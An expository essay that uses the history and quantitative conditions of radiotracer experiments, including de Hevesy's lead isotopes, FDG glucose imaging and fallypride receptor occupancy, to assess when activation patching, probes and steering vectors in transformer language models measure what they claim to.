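# The radiotracer principle as a model for probing and patching neural networks

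## The radiotracer method and what it would mean for a neural network

A radiotracer is a radioactively labelled substance that an experimenter adds to a system in an amount too small to change it. The label gives off radiation, so a detector can follow the substance through a chemical reaction, a plant or a human body. Its path shows what the system does with the unlabelled version of the substance. Chemists have used radiotracers since 1913, and nuclear medicine depends on them.

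Researchers study the inside of artificial neural networks in a way that resembles a radiotracer experiment. They record the numbers a network computes between input and output, replace or add to some of them, and infer from the result what the network was doing. That inference can be wrong if the intervention changed how the network works. Tracer chemists have faced the same problem for a century, and their rules for a valid experiment provide a standard for judging the newer methods.

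### Lead that could not be purified

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester held several hundred kilograms of lead from the Joachimsthal mines, a gift from the Austrian government. The lead contained radium D, a radioactive substance that Rutherford wanted in strong samples. But the lead absorbed the radium D's radiation, which made the gift nearly useless. Rutherford asked a young Hungarian chemist, George de Hevesy, to separate the radium D from the lead.

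In his Nobel lecture, *Some applications of isotopic indicators*, De Hevesy (1944) said that the effort lasted almost two years and failed completely. In his collected papers, *Adventures in Radioisotope Research*, Hevesy (1962) added that he sometimes seemed to have succeeded, until he found that he had separated radium E, the form of bismuth into which radium D decays. Friedrich Paneth, who was in Vienna and did not know of the Manchester work, had tried just as hard and also failed.

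No chemical method could have separated radium D from lead, because radium D is an isotope of lead, a form whose atoms differ from those of ordinary lead in mass but hardly at all in chemistry. De Hevesy decided to make use of this. If no operation separates the two, radium D goes wherever the lead goes, in the same proportion, and measuring its radiation shows how much lead is there.

The Nobel lecture gives an example. Dissolve 1 g of lead, in the form of lead nitrate, in water. Add radium D of negligible weight, but enough of it to show one million units of activity on an electroscope, the instrument that then served to measure radiation. Each unit now stands for a millionth of the lead, or 1/1000 mg. Put the solution through any series of operations, however intricate, and measure one of the fractions that come out. If the fraction shows one unit, it holds 1/1000 mg of the lead from the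 original gram. In general:

lead in the fraction = total lead × (activity of the fraction ÷ total activity)

The result covers only lead that was in the flask when the radium D went in. Lead that entered later, for instance from the glassware, is unlabelled, so the electroscope doesn't detect it.

De Hevesy and Paneth first used the method early in 1913, on salts that barely dissolve. For lead chromate, they labelled the lead with thorium B, another of its isotopes, evaporated a few cubic centimetres of saturated solution and measured the almost invisible residue. The solubility was 2 × 10⁻⁷ moles per litre. They also tested the method's assumption that isotopes of an element behave alike chemically. They prepared visible amounts of radium D, compared the electrode potential of its peroxide with that of lead peroxide, and could not tell the two apart. Two earlier failed separations had shown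 only that nobody had found a difference, but here they looked for one in a property they could measure.

### Five conditions

De Hevesy's rule of three works only if several conditions hold at once. Solomon, in *Equations for Tracer Experiments*, gave physiologists two of them: the tracer follows its unlabelled isotope faithfully in every reaction, and injecting it does not significantly disturb the body's normal metabolism. Sommariva, Caviglia and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematical Models for FDG Kinetics in Cancer*, give a longer list for positron emission tomography (PET), which images tracers in living patients. Together with what chemists have learned about labels, these make five requirements. In this list, "tracer" means the labelled substance the experimenter adds, and "tracee" means the unlabelled substance already in the system.

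1. The tracer behaves like the tracee.
2. The dose is too small to matter.
3. The label stays attached to what it marks, and an instrument can detect it.
4. The system is in a steady state, or the experimenter models its changes.
5. A model turns the measured distribution into a statement about function.

A tracer doesn't behave exactly like its tracee, because atoms of different mass react at slightly different rates. This difference, called the isotope effect, is larger when the reaction breaks a bond to the labelled atom and very small for heavy elements. De Hevesy noted that the phosphorus isotopes he used differ in mass by 3 percent, while deuterium differs from ordinary hydrogen by 100 percent, so he did not consider deuterium an ideal indicator.

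Sniegoski, Frush and Isbell (1961), in *Tritium-Labeled Compounds VII. Isotope Effects in the Oxidation of d-Mannitols-C14*, measured the effect using mannitol, a sugar alcohol whose molecule has two identical halves. The bacterium *Acetobacter suboxydans* can oxidise either half. The chemists labelled one half and measured how often the bacterium oxidised it rather than the other, so every molecule contained its own control. With carbon-14 at the second carbon atom, the labelled half reacted at 0.93 times the rate of the unlabelled half. With tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, attached to that same carbon, the ratio was 0.23, so inferring the rate from the tritium count without correction would have given a value more than four times too low. Tritium on the third carbon gave a ratio of 0.70, and tritium on the first carbon had no measurable effect.

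So the same isotope in the same molecule was a good tracer in one position and a poor one in another. A tracer is good or bad only for a particular process, and we have to know something about that process to judge the tracer.

How small a dose must be depends partly on how closely the tracer behaves like the ordinary substance. Wilkinson (2016), in *Historical and contemporary stable isotope tracer approaches to studying mammalian protein metabolism*, reports that mammals show only limited effects from carbon-13 even at levels approaching 60 percent, whereas heavily deuterated molecules can slow enzyme reactions. Dilution can reduce such differences in behavior. De Hevesy used water containing half a percent of heavy water to measure how long water stays in the human body (13.5 days on average). At that dilution, most of the deuterium is in molecules with one heavy and one ordinary hydrogen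 atom, which behave very much like ordinary water.

Even a tracer that is chemically identical to the natural substance can disturb the system if the dose is too large. A large infusion of glucose labeled with carbon-13, for example, raises the blood sugar that the experiment set out to observe. Wolfe, in *Measurement of Energy Substrate Metabolism Using Stable Isotopes*, therefore defines a tracer dose as an infusion rate that is trivial compared with the body's own turnover of the substance. The error from too large a dose is called the mass effect. It matters most for PET tracers that bind to receptors, which should usually occupy no more than about 5 percent of the receptors. Sommariva and colleagues also set a minimum dose, which must contain enough molecules for a continuous model to describe their spread.

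The third condition is less trivial than it sounds. De Hevesy dissolved labelled lead nitrate together with unlabelled lead chloride, separated the two salts by crystallisation, and found the radioactivity spread equally between them, because the salts had exchanged lead ions in solution. When he repeated the experiment with tetraphenyl lead, in which the lead is bonded to carbon, in place of lead chloride, all the radioactivity stayed in the nitrate. A label on dissolved lead nitrate therefore traces the lead but can't show where the original nitrate went. Phosphorus in lecithin, a fat in cell membranes, does not exchange like this, so labelled lecithin in an organ proves that the body has built new lecithin since the label was injected.

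A molecule can also lose its label, as happened in the mannitol experiment when oxidation at the second carbon removed all the tritium. *Serotonin biosynthesis as a predictive marker of serotonin pharmacodynamics and disease-induced dysregulation* rejects deuterium as a label for tracing the amino acid tryptophan because deuterium can exchange away and its isotope effects can reach a factor of 7, compared with less than 1.1 for carbon-13 and nitrogen-15.

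Steady state matters because a tracer measurement compares amounts at different times. After a single injection of labelled phosphate, the radioactivity of the blood plasma rises and then falls, or falls from the start, depending on the route of injection. The amount of tracer the bones take up then depends on this changing supply as well as on their own rate of renewal. De Hevesy avoided this problem by injecting rabbits repeatedly, in varying amounts, to keep the plasma radioactivity nearly constant for 50 days. Wolfe describes a similar remedy for people exercising, whose use of glucose changes quickly. The experimenter uses a pilot study to find out how much exercise will shift the proportion of tracer in the blood, then adjusts the infusion to offset the shift.

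The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because a picture of where the tracer went can look like the answer. De Hevesy found that 98 days after rats began to receive labelled phosphate, 92 percent of the label still in their bodies was in the skeleton. He did not conclude that the skeleton had largely renewed itself, because the labelled phosphate might have settled only on the outer layers of the bone crystals. To measure renewal, he compared the activity of a milligram of bone phosphorus with that of a milligram of plasma phosphorus. If 1 percent of the bone mineral is new, the first figure will be a hundredth of the second. In the rabbits with constant plasma activity, this calculation showed that 93 percent of the shaft of the long bones had not changed in 50 days.

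Solomon put such reasoning into equations. Suppose red blood cells sit in plasma that contains radioactive potassium. Let P be the amount of tracer in the plasma and Q the amount in the cells. Then

dQ/dt = k₁P − k₂Q

where k₁ and k₂ are the rates of transfer into the cells and out of them. The experimenter measures P and Q over time and works back to the rates. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, and inverse problems can have more than one solution. Solomon warned that a sum of exponential curves has so many adjustable constants that reading physiology into a good fit takes great care. Sommariva and colleagues want a proof, before any fitting, that the data can determine the rates uniquely, and this need limits how many compartments a model may have. A richer model may be closer to the truth and still be useless, because the measurements cannot tell its versions apart.

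### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts in detail, but a few are enough here.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). An attention head carries information between positions in the text. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, adds up the vectors at those positions using the weights, and multiplies the sum by learned matrices. The MLP processes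 each position separately, using two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them.

Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it:

after attention = vector + outputs of the heads
after the MLP = after attention + output of the MLP

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. An activation is any number or vector the network computes along the way. The weights are the learned numbers in the matrices, and they stay fixed while the network processes an input.

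Because everything enters the residual stream by addition, the logits are a sum of direct contributions from each head and each MLP, apart from a final rescaling. These direct contributions don't show a component's full effect, because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so a change to one head alters what many others compute. Current models also normalise the vector before each component, classically by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Adding a large vector to the residual stream raises the standard deviation, which shrinks everything else in the stream before it reaches the next component, including signals unrelated to the added vector.

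### Probes, patches, added vectors and gradients

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on recorded activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes probes as linear or logistic regression models that learn the direction in which a concept lies. To build one, a researcher might collect activations from many sentences, note whether each subject is singular or plural, and fit a weight vector w and bias b so that w·a + b is positive for the plural activations a and negative for the rest. Software can copy activations without disturbing the run, so a probe has no equivalent of a radiotracer's dose. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) contrasts probes with patching because a probe can show that information is decodable from the activations, but not whether the network's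 answer depends on it.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another and measures how the output changes. For example, the clean run could use the input "The capital of France is", and the counterfactual run "The capital of Italy is". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose it is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the counterfactual run. A researcher repeats the counterfactual run but inserts the activation from the clean run at one layer and one position. If the logit difference rises to +3, the inserted activation carried most of the information that separates the two answers. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) repeats this at every layer to find where the information that matters for a behaviour arises.

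The replacement can go in the other direction too. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) starts from the clean run and inserts the counterfactual value, which gives the effect

ΔL = L(clean run with a replaced by a′) − L(clean run)

where a is the original activation, a′ its counterfactual value and L any measure of the output. Restoring an answer and destroying one are different experiments. If two heads can each supply the same information, removing one may do no harm, although inserting either would restore the answer.

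Such choices affect the results. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Zhang and Nanda's finding that patching results varied substantially with the metric and method. It also cites Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to treat a patch as evidence of a causal contribution under one specified setup, not as a full account of the model's algorithm.

Researchers can add a vector to an existing activation instead of replacing it. The activation a becomes a + αv, where v is a direction in activation space and α sets the strength. They usually obtain v by subtracting activations recorded under one condition from those recorded under a contrasting one, for example activations on negative text from activations on positive text. When they add v to change the model's behaviour, they call it a steering vector.

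A gradient is the rate at which an output score changes as each activation changes by a very small amount. Computing this sensitivity requires no change to the run. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two activations gives an estimate of what a patch would do, ΔL ≈ (a′ − a)·∇L. Researchers call this attribution patching, and it takes little computation. The estimate is good when the output responds roughly linearly to the change, and can be badly off otherwise.

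### What would be the tracer?

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) matches five kinds of brain scan to methods for examining neural networks, and compares temporary changes to activations to a contrast agent that the body clears after the scan. The comparison is fair for the weights, which are the same before and after. However, a substance that leaves the body within hours can still alter the organ during the scan. A patching experiment observes only what happens during the run, so the comparison leaves open whether the dose is small enough not to disturb the network in that time.

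*Transformer Field Theory* (2026) comes closer to the tracer problem, using mathematics borrowed from physics. It treats a patch as a source placed at one point in the network and measures how the response spreads from there. This is a natural way to study where a disturbance goes, but whether the disturbance follows the same path as the network's own signals is a separate question. De Hevesy answered the equivalent question in chemistry by using radioactive lead that could not be chemically separated from ordinary lead.

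Applying the radiotracer method to a neural network requires defining the label, the dose and the tracee, and none of the three is obvious.

The tracee might be an activation vector or a piece of information the vector carries, such as the fact that the text is about France. The choice matters because one vector carries many pieces of information, and a patch replaces all of them. Neither candidate is a substance like lead, whose atoms do not multiply or disappear in a flask. De Hevesy could therefore add up his fractions and account for the whole gram, but a network can copy a signal to many places or cancel it in a later layer. The effects of separate patches therefore need not add up to the effect of applying them all together, and the simple proportion in the Nobel lecture has no obvious counterpart in a network.

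A label should make something detectable without affecting what happens to it. Radium D met this requirement because an electroscope could detect its radiation, which was independent of the chemistry of lead. In a typical patching experiment, researchers detect the patch only through the network's answer, so the patch must change the behaviour under study to be detected. This is more like giving a drug and watching the patient than following a tracer. An inserted vector would be much closer to a label if researchers could find it again in later layers while the answer stayed the same.

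The obvious first measure of dose is the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. The mannitol experiment is a reason to distrust it, because the harm there depended on the label's position. A short vector in a direction to which later layers respond strongly may have a larger effect than a long one in another direction. A patch taken from a real run has an ordinary length but may still put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, because the surrounding activations come from a different sentence.

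A neural network has one advantage over a living body as a subject for this method. If the weights and input are held fixed, a researcher can repeat a run with the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, and so compare a disturbed run with an otherwise identical undisturbed one. Physiologists have never had such a control. The comparison makes the effect of an intervention easy to measure exactly, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from the network's ordinary working rather than from the intervention itself.

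## Two PET tracers: measuring glucose use and dopamine receptors

Doctors use PET to measure how fast a tissue consumes glucose, and drug researchers use it to estimate how many receptors of a given type are available in the brain. Unlike radium D, which is chemically identical to lead, the usual glucose tracer, fluorodeoxyglucose (FDG), is a different molecule from glucose, and the method relies on that difference. Fallypride, a tracer for dopamine receptors, poses a problem in mice because a dose large enough to detect also occupies many of the receptors.

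### A sugar the brain cannot finish burning

For decades physiologists could measure the energy use of a living brain only as a whole. Their standard method showed no change during mental arithmetic, deep sleep or sedation. Sokoloff (1981), in *Localization of Functional Activity in the Central Nervous System*, pointed out that energy use could still have changed in individual regions, because a rise in one could offset a fall in another.

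Radioactive glucose could not reliably show how much glucose each brain region used, because the brain turns glucose into carbon dioxide, which the blood carries away. In a 1957 experiment on people, significant amounts of carbon-14 from the labeled glucose were leaving the brain as carbon dioxide within two minutes of the start of the infusion. A picture taken half an hour later would miss much of the glucose that the busiest regions had used.

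Sokoloff, Reivich and colleagues (1977), in *The [14C]Deoxyglucose Method for the Measurement of Local Cerebral Glucose Utilization*, described a tracer made by labelling 2-deoxyglucose with carbon-14. Deoxyglucose is glucose without the oxygen atom on its second carbon. The protein that carries glucose between blood and brain also carries deoxyglucose, in both directions. Inside the tissue, the enzyme hexokinase attaches a phosphate group to either sugar. Cells can then break glucose phosphate down to carbon dioxide and water, but the next enzyme in the chain cannot convert deoxyglucose phosphate. The brain also has very little of the enzyme activity that would remove the phosphate, so deoxyglucose phosphate remains where it formed, at least for the length of an experiment.

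The tracer takes the same route as glucose up to the step Sokoloff wanted to measure, then stops. A tracer that behaved exactly like glucose would better meet the first of the five conditions but produce a worse image.

FDG works the same way in people. *Glucose metabolism following human traumatic brain injury* describes how the method was adapted. Radioactive fluorine-18 replaces carbon-14 as the label, and a ring of detectors around the head measures its radiation, whereas Sokoloff's group had to remove and slice the animal's brain.

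### From radioactivity to a rate

Let P be the concentration of tracer in the plasma, F the free tracer in the tissue and T the trapped tracer. Then

dF/dt = K₁P − (k₂ + k₃)F
dT/dt = k₃F

K₁ describes the tracer's entry from the blood, k₂ its return to the blood, and k₃ phosphorylation, in which hexokinase adds a phosphate. A fourth constant, k₄, describes the loss of that phosphate, but *FDG-PET imaging in mild traumatic brain injury* notes that it is typically insignificant for FDG. The equations are Solomon's for potassium in red blood cells, with an added step, phosphorylation, that traps the tracer in the cell.

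A free tracer molecule in the tissue either returns to the blood or ends up in the trap. Hexokinase therefore traps a share k₃/(k₂ + k₃) of what enters. Multiplying this share by the rate of entry gives

net clearance = K₁k₃ / (k₂ + k₃)

which is the volume of plasma whose tracer a gram of tissue traps each minute.

Sokoloff's averages for grey matter in conscious rats were 0.189 for K₁, 0.245 for k₂ and 0.052 for k₃. These values imply that the tissue traps about 18 percent of the deoxyglucose that enters it, and that the net clearance is 0.033 ml per gram per minute. The averages for white matter (0.079, 0.133 and 0.020) imply a net clearance of 0.010. Net clearance is therefore about three times as high in grey matter as in white matter, which matches the ratio Sokoloff reports for glucose use. Gjedde and Wong (2022), in *Four decades of mapping and quantifying neuroreceptors at work in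 vivo*, estimate that for glucose analogues in general, about 10 percent of the analogue in the brain's circulation crosses into the tissue, and hexokinase converts about a third of that.

To get from the tracer to glucose, the experimenter needs the concentration of glucose in the plasma and a correction for the differences between the two molecules. *G6Pase location in the endoplasmic reticulum* gives the conventional formula:

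glucose use = net clearance × plasma glucose ÷ lumped constant

Suppose the plasma holds 10 µmol of glucose per ml and the lumped constant is 0.464, the value for conscious rats. Grey matter with a net clearance of 0.033 then uses 0.71 µmol of glucose per gram per minute, within the range of roughly 0.5 to 2 that Sokoloff measured.

Researchers use rate constants measured in other animals instead of fitting them for each one. In Sokoloff's protocol, they inject at most 2.5 µmol of deoxyglucose per kilogram, draw arterial blood repeatedly, and kill the animal after about 45 minutes. They freeze the brain, cut it into slices 20 micrometres thick, and lay the slices against X-ray film for five or six days, next to plastic standards of known radioactivity. Free and trapped deoxyglucose look the same on the film, so the experimenters have to wait until little free tracer is left before killing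 the animal. If they wait too long, the trapped product begins to escape. The result depends more on the borrowed rate constants at 30 minutes than at 45, when the dependence is small.

### The lumped constant

The lumped constant is the brain's net clearance of the tracer divided by its net clearance of glucose. Sokoloff's group measured it by keeping the concentration of deoxyglucose in an animal's plasma constant and comparing arterial with venous blood to see how much of each sugar the brain had removed. The rat's value of 0.464 means that, at equal concentrations, its brain's net uptake of deoxyglucose is less than half that of glucose. The value was 0.344 in monkeys, 0.411 in cats and 0.558 in dogs.

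In humans the published values are further apart. *Kinetic modeling and parametric imaging with dynamic PET for oncological applications* cites one measurement of 0.52 and another of 0.81, and adds that researchers set the constant to 1 for simplicity. Using 0.52 instead of 0.81 raises every estimate of glucose use by 56 percent. The error cancels in a comparison of two regions or two scans only if the true constant is the same in both.

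There is a reason to doubt that it is. Suppose the tracer crosses between blood and brain, in either direction, at τ times the rate of glucose, and hexokinase phosphorylates it at φ times the rate of glucose. The equations above then give

lumped constant = φ + (τ − φ) × (share of entering tracer that the tissue traps)

The constant is close to φ when most of the tracer returns to the blood and close to τ when the tissue traps nearly all of it. Anything that changes the trapped share, including neurons working harder, therefore changes the constant. *The Effects of Capillary Transit Time Heterogeneity (CTH) on the Cerebral Uptake* models this with ratios of 0.3 and 1.4 for the two steps, and the constant varies by 21 percent between rest and stimulation, the states that many brain scans compare. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) raises blood-brain glucose transfer capacity and hexokinase activity*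 reports that the constant is higher when blood sugar is low.

Direct measurements have been more reassuring. Sokoloff found no significant difference between conscious rats, anaesthetised rats and rats breathing extra carbon dioxide, but individual values varied by about 0.1 around the averages, so a ten percent shift would have been hard to detect. *Effect of starvation on brain glucose metabolism and 18F-2-fluoro-2-deoxyglucose uptake* compared tracer uptake with directly measured glucose use in the brains of fed and starved mice and found a stable ratio. Earlier studies of the same question in living subjects had given conflicting results.

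The correction factor is therefore good enough for many comparisons if someone has measured it under conditions like those of the experiment. In principle, an intervention on a neural network could also have a correction factor if it differs from the network's own signal in a known way. Finding that factor would require an independent measurement of the signal, like the one venous blood provided for glucose.

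### Use and need

The best evidence that glucose use follows neural activity comes from the visual system of monkeys. Signals from the two eyes reach the visual cortex in alternating columns, each 0.3 to 0.5 mm wide. When both eyes were open, Sokoloff's maps showed no columns, because all of them were equally active. When both eyes were covered, the cortex looked fainter on the maps but still showed no columns. Covering one eye produced alternating light and dark stripes that matched the columns other researchers had found with electrodes. The maps showed the columns only when the two eyes received different input, and activation patching needs a counterfactual run for a similar reason.

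Wax in both ears had a comparable effect on rats: glucose use in the auditory structures fell by 35 to 60 percent.

These results show that a region's glucose use rises and falls with its activity, but not that the animal needs the region for what it is doing. In eyeblink conditioning, for example, an animal hears a tone shortly before a puff of air reaches its eye, and after many repetitions it blinks at the tone alone. According to *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents*, animals without a telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cerebral cortex, can still learn this, while animals without a cerebellum lose the learned blink. Yet PET scans show activity in the cortex during such learning, and *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* lists the hippocampus and prefrontal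 cortex among the areas that imaging has implicated in humans.

The lesions were in animals and the scans in people, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other. The cortex might contribute to the learning in an intact brain even though a damaged brain can learn without it. Still, the scans alone could not have shown that the learning requires the cerebellum but not the telencephalon.

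Drug studies have the same limit. A drug may act on one structure and thereby change the glucose use of every structure further along the pathway, so the tracer identifies only candidates for where the drug acts directly. Sokoloff's remedy was to cut the inputs to a structure and give the drug again. If the structure's glucose use still changes, the drug acts there directly. If the change disappears, the drug probably acted through the severed pathway.

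### Why the tracer is linear when the system is not

The equations for deoxyglucose use fixed rate constants, which is correct for the tracer even though the carrier and hexokinase both saturate. At high sugar concentrations, most of the carrier and enzyme molecules are already occupied, so doubling the concentration does not double the rate.

Suppose a system clears a substance at the rate

total clearance = Vx / (K + x)

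where x is the amount present, V the maximum rate and K the amount at which the rate is half of V. Let y be the labelled part of x. If the system handles labelled and unlabelled molecules alike, the labelled part accounts for a fraction y/x of the clearance:

labelled clearance = (y/x) × Vx / (K + x) = y × V / (K + x)

As long as y is tiny, it hardly affects x, so V/(K + x) is effectively fixed and labelled clearance is proportional to y. The system is as nonlinear as before, but the amount of unlabelled substance determines the fractional clearance rate for both.

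Take V = 10, K = 1 and an unlabelled amount of 4, and add 0.01 labelled units:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled clearance | 0 | 0.020 | +0.020 |
| Unlabelled clearance | 8.000 | 7.984 | −0.016 |
| Total clearance | 8.000 | 8.004 | +0.004 |

An experimenter who could follow the label would find the labelled molecules leaving at a rate of 2 per unit, the same rate as the original substance before they were added (8 ÷ 4). One who could measure only total clearance would see it rise by 0.004, or 0.4 per unit added, because the labelled molecules take places that unlabelled ones would have had.

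Both answers are correct. The first, 2, describes the existing flow as the fraction of the substance that leaves in a given time, and equals the height of the clearance curve divided by x. The second, 0.4, describes how much the outflow would rise if there were slightly more of the substance, and equals the slope of the curve, VK/(K + x)². They differ by a factor of 1 + x/K, which is 5 here. This factor doesn't depend on the dose, so a dose a thousand times smaller would not narrow the gap. The two answers agree only when x is far below K, where the system is nearly linear.

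Antibodies provide a real instance. Immunoglobulin G (IgG) is the commonest antibody in the blood. Cells continually take it in, and a receptor rescues some of it and returns it to the blood, while the cells break down the rest. Kendrick, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of a Compartmental Model of Endogenous Immunoglobulin G Metabolism*, write the fraction lost per day as

fraction lost = k − V / (K + x)

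where k is the rate at which cells take in IgG, V the maximum rate of rescue, and K the amount of IgG at which rescue runs at half its maximum. Here the rescue saturates, so the fraction lost rises with the amount of IgG in the blood.

A typical experiment injects 0.5 to 1 mg of labelled IgG. Kendrick and colleagues simulated a dose of 0.01 µmol, the upper end of those in use, in a person with 5 µmol of IgG in the plasma, the low end of their data. The full nonlinear model and a linear model with a fixed fraction lost gave indistinguishable curves. At a dose of 10 µmol, twice the person's own plasma IgG, the curves differed noticeably.

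In this system, by contrast, the response overstates the existing flow. The slope of the loss is k − VK/(K + x)², which is larger than the fraction lost. Extra antibody raises the total loss by more than its own share because it displaces some of the person's own IgG from the rescue receptors. We therefore need to know which process saturates to tell whether a response will overstate or understate the flow.

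This matters in treating multiple myeloma. In about half of patients, the cancer secretes a single kind of IgG, and doctors use its level in the blood to measure the tumour. If the tumour halves, production halves, but the IgG level falls by less than half because the body now saves a larger fraction of it from breakdown. An earlier study of eleven patients, cited by Kendrick and colleagues, concluded that changes in IgG understated changes in the tumour. A single tracer injection measures the fraction lost at one IgG level and cannot predict how that fraction will change at other levels. To find that relationship, researchers combined tracer results from 41 people with very different IgG levels.

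The amount of a substance and the flow through it can even move in opposite directions. Wang, Wondisford and colleagues (2020), in *Metabolic Flux Analysis*, give the example of sildenafil, a drug that blocks the breakdown of a signalling molecule called cGMP, so the amount of cGMP rises while the flow through it falls. They compare amount and flow to the density of cars on a road and the flow of traffic, since a still photograph shows how many cars there are but not how fast they are moving.

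Linearity also lets a tracer separate two routes to the same product. In a steady state, the labelled fraction of a product is the average of the labelled fractions of its sources, weighted by how much each supplies. If one source is fully labelled, the other is unlabelled, and 30 percent of the product carries the label, then 30 percent came from the labelled source. If both sources are fully labelled, the product is too, regardless of how much each supplied. Wang and colleagues therefore advise choosing a tracer that labels the converging routes differently. The same difficulty arises when two attention heads write the same vector into the residual stream, because how much each head supplied can't be determined from the sum.

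### The same arithmetic in a network

A researcher who adds a small vector to a network's activations and watches the output measures the network's response to a change, as does an experimenter who can see only total clearance. A smaller vector gives a cleaner measurement of this response, which in the limit is a gradient, but it still doesn't measure the existing flow.

Normalisation makes the gap between response and contribution as wide as it can be. A simplified version divides a vector by its length, so an activation of length 4 comes out with length 1. If 0.01 is added in the same direction, the output doesn't change, so the response is exactly zero. But about 0.25 percent of the output now comes from the addition, and the original activation's contribution has fallen by the same amount. A patching experiment here would find no effect from a direction that makes up the whole signal.

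We could work out the shares in this example because it has one step with a simple formula. Over many layers this becomes much harder, and not only because there is more to calculate. A radioactive atom remains distinct after it mixes with others, but when a network adds 0.01 to 4, later layers receive only 4.01, with no sign of which part was there first. An experimenter can track the parts separately outside the network, but has to choose and defend a rule for dividing the output whenever two parts pass through a nonlinear function together. For de Hevesy's lead, the rule follows from chemistry, because molecules that behave alike share the flow in proportion to their numbers.

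### When the dose fills the receptors

All of this assumes that the amount of tracer is tiny compared with whatever determines the rate. For receptor tracers, that is the number of receptors, which may be very small. Only some of the molecules in a dose carry a radioactive atom. The scanner detects only those, but the others bind to the receptors just as well. The lower the molar activity (the radioactivity per mole of substance), the more substance must be injected to get the same signal.

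Tóth, Tari and colleagues (2026), in *The Binding of the High Affinity Radioligand Fallypride to the D2-dopamine Receptor*, tested how much this matters. They scanned eight mice three times each within two weeks. One scan used fallypride labelled with carbon-11, which they could make with high molar activity. The other two used a fluorine-18 version, either right after production or about two hours later. Two hours is roughly one half-life of fluorine-18, so the older batch had lost about half its radioactivity but still contained the same amount of fallypride. The mice received similar amounts of radioactivity in each scan, between 11 and 13 megabecquerels on average.

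| Injection | Molar activity (GBq/µmol) | Fallypride injected (µg) | Binding potential | Estimated occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-11 | 153.3 | 0.03 | 13.5 | 19% |
| Fluorine-18, fresh | 44.9 | 0.11 | 8.6 | 41% |
| Fluorine-18, two hours old | 21.2 | 0.21 | 5.3 | 64% |

Binding potential is an index of the receptors available to the tracer. Gjedde and Wong define it as the rate constant for binding divided by the rate constant for release. The table gives values for the striatum, a region rich in dopamine receptors. Occupancy, the share of receptors that the fallypride filled, was far above the conventional 5 percent limit after all three injections.

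In the same mice, the binding potential was 38 percent lower with the two-hour-old batch than with the fresh one. A laboratory that scanned its untreated mice in the morning and its treated mice in the afternoon could mistakenly conclude that the treatment had removed more than a third of the receptors. Tóth and colleagues note that published studies rarely report the injected mass or the molar activity at injection, so readers usually can't check for this error.

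The study has weaknesses. The carbon-11 scan always came last, and data from two of the eight mice in that group were lost. But the two fluorine-18 scans were done in random order and show the same trend, so scan order cannot explain the whole effect.

The occupancies are also estimates from a curve fitted to all 22 scans, since no scan used a negligible dose. They are reasonably consistent with each other. If the tracer filled 19 percent of the receptors and left a binding potential of 13.5, the binding potential with no receptors occupied should have been 13.5 ÷ 0.81, or 16.7. The same calculation gives 14.6 and 14.7 for the other two conditions. This agreement is not independent evidence, because the occupancies came from the same scans.

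Without that estimate, the carbon-11 scan would have been the best available baseline, but a misleading one. Takano, Varrone and colleagues (2016), in *Guidelines to PET measurements of the target occupancy in the brain*, calculate a drug's occupancy as the fall in binding potential divided by the baseline binding potential. With the carbon-11 scan as the baseline, the fluorine-18 injections would appear to fill 36 and 61 percent of the receptors instead of 41 and 64, because the calculation would miss the receptors that the carbon-11 injection had already filled.

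A smaller injection would give a poorer image. A human brain weighs about 700 times as much as a rat's, and a scanner for small animals divides the rat's brain into much smaller volumes. Each of these should ideally supply as many detections as a larger volume does in a person, so researchers inject more radioactivity per kilogram, and therefore more fallypride. Raising the molar activity is a better remedy, and Tóth and colleagues report that another group has since done this for fluorine-18.

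This is much less of a problem for FDG. Sokoloff's limit of 2.5 µmol of deoxyglucose per kilogram is several hundred times the molar dose of fallypride that occupied 19 percent of the receptors, but it still counts as a trace because the body contains so much glucose and uses it so quickly.

### Finding a harmless dose

Pharmacologists can look for a safe dose by raising the dose until something changes. In *Assessment of glucagon receptor occupancy by Positron Emission Tomography in non-human primates*, Eriksson, Velikyan and colleagues (2019) did this in monkeys with a tracer for the glucagon receptor, which is common in the liver. They injected up to 67 µg per kilogram. As the dose rose, binding fell in the liver but did not change in the spleen, where they expected few of these receptors. The mass effect was negligible below 0.2 µg per kilogram, and half of the receptors were occupied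 at 0.7 µg per kilogram.

A dose whose effect seems negligible can still occupy a substantial share of the receptors. On a simple saturation curve with half-occupancy at 0.7 µg per kilogram, a dose of 0.2 µg per kilogram fills 0.2 ÷ 0.9 of the receptors, or 22 percent. For their later experiments, Eriksson and colleagues used about 0.05 µg per kilogram, which fills about 7 percent on the same curve and is much closer to the convention. Calculating the occupancy is a stronger test than looking for a change in noisy scans. Similarly, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that an intervention left a network undisturbed, because the answer may not reflect internal changes.

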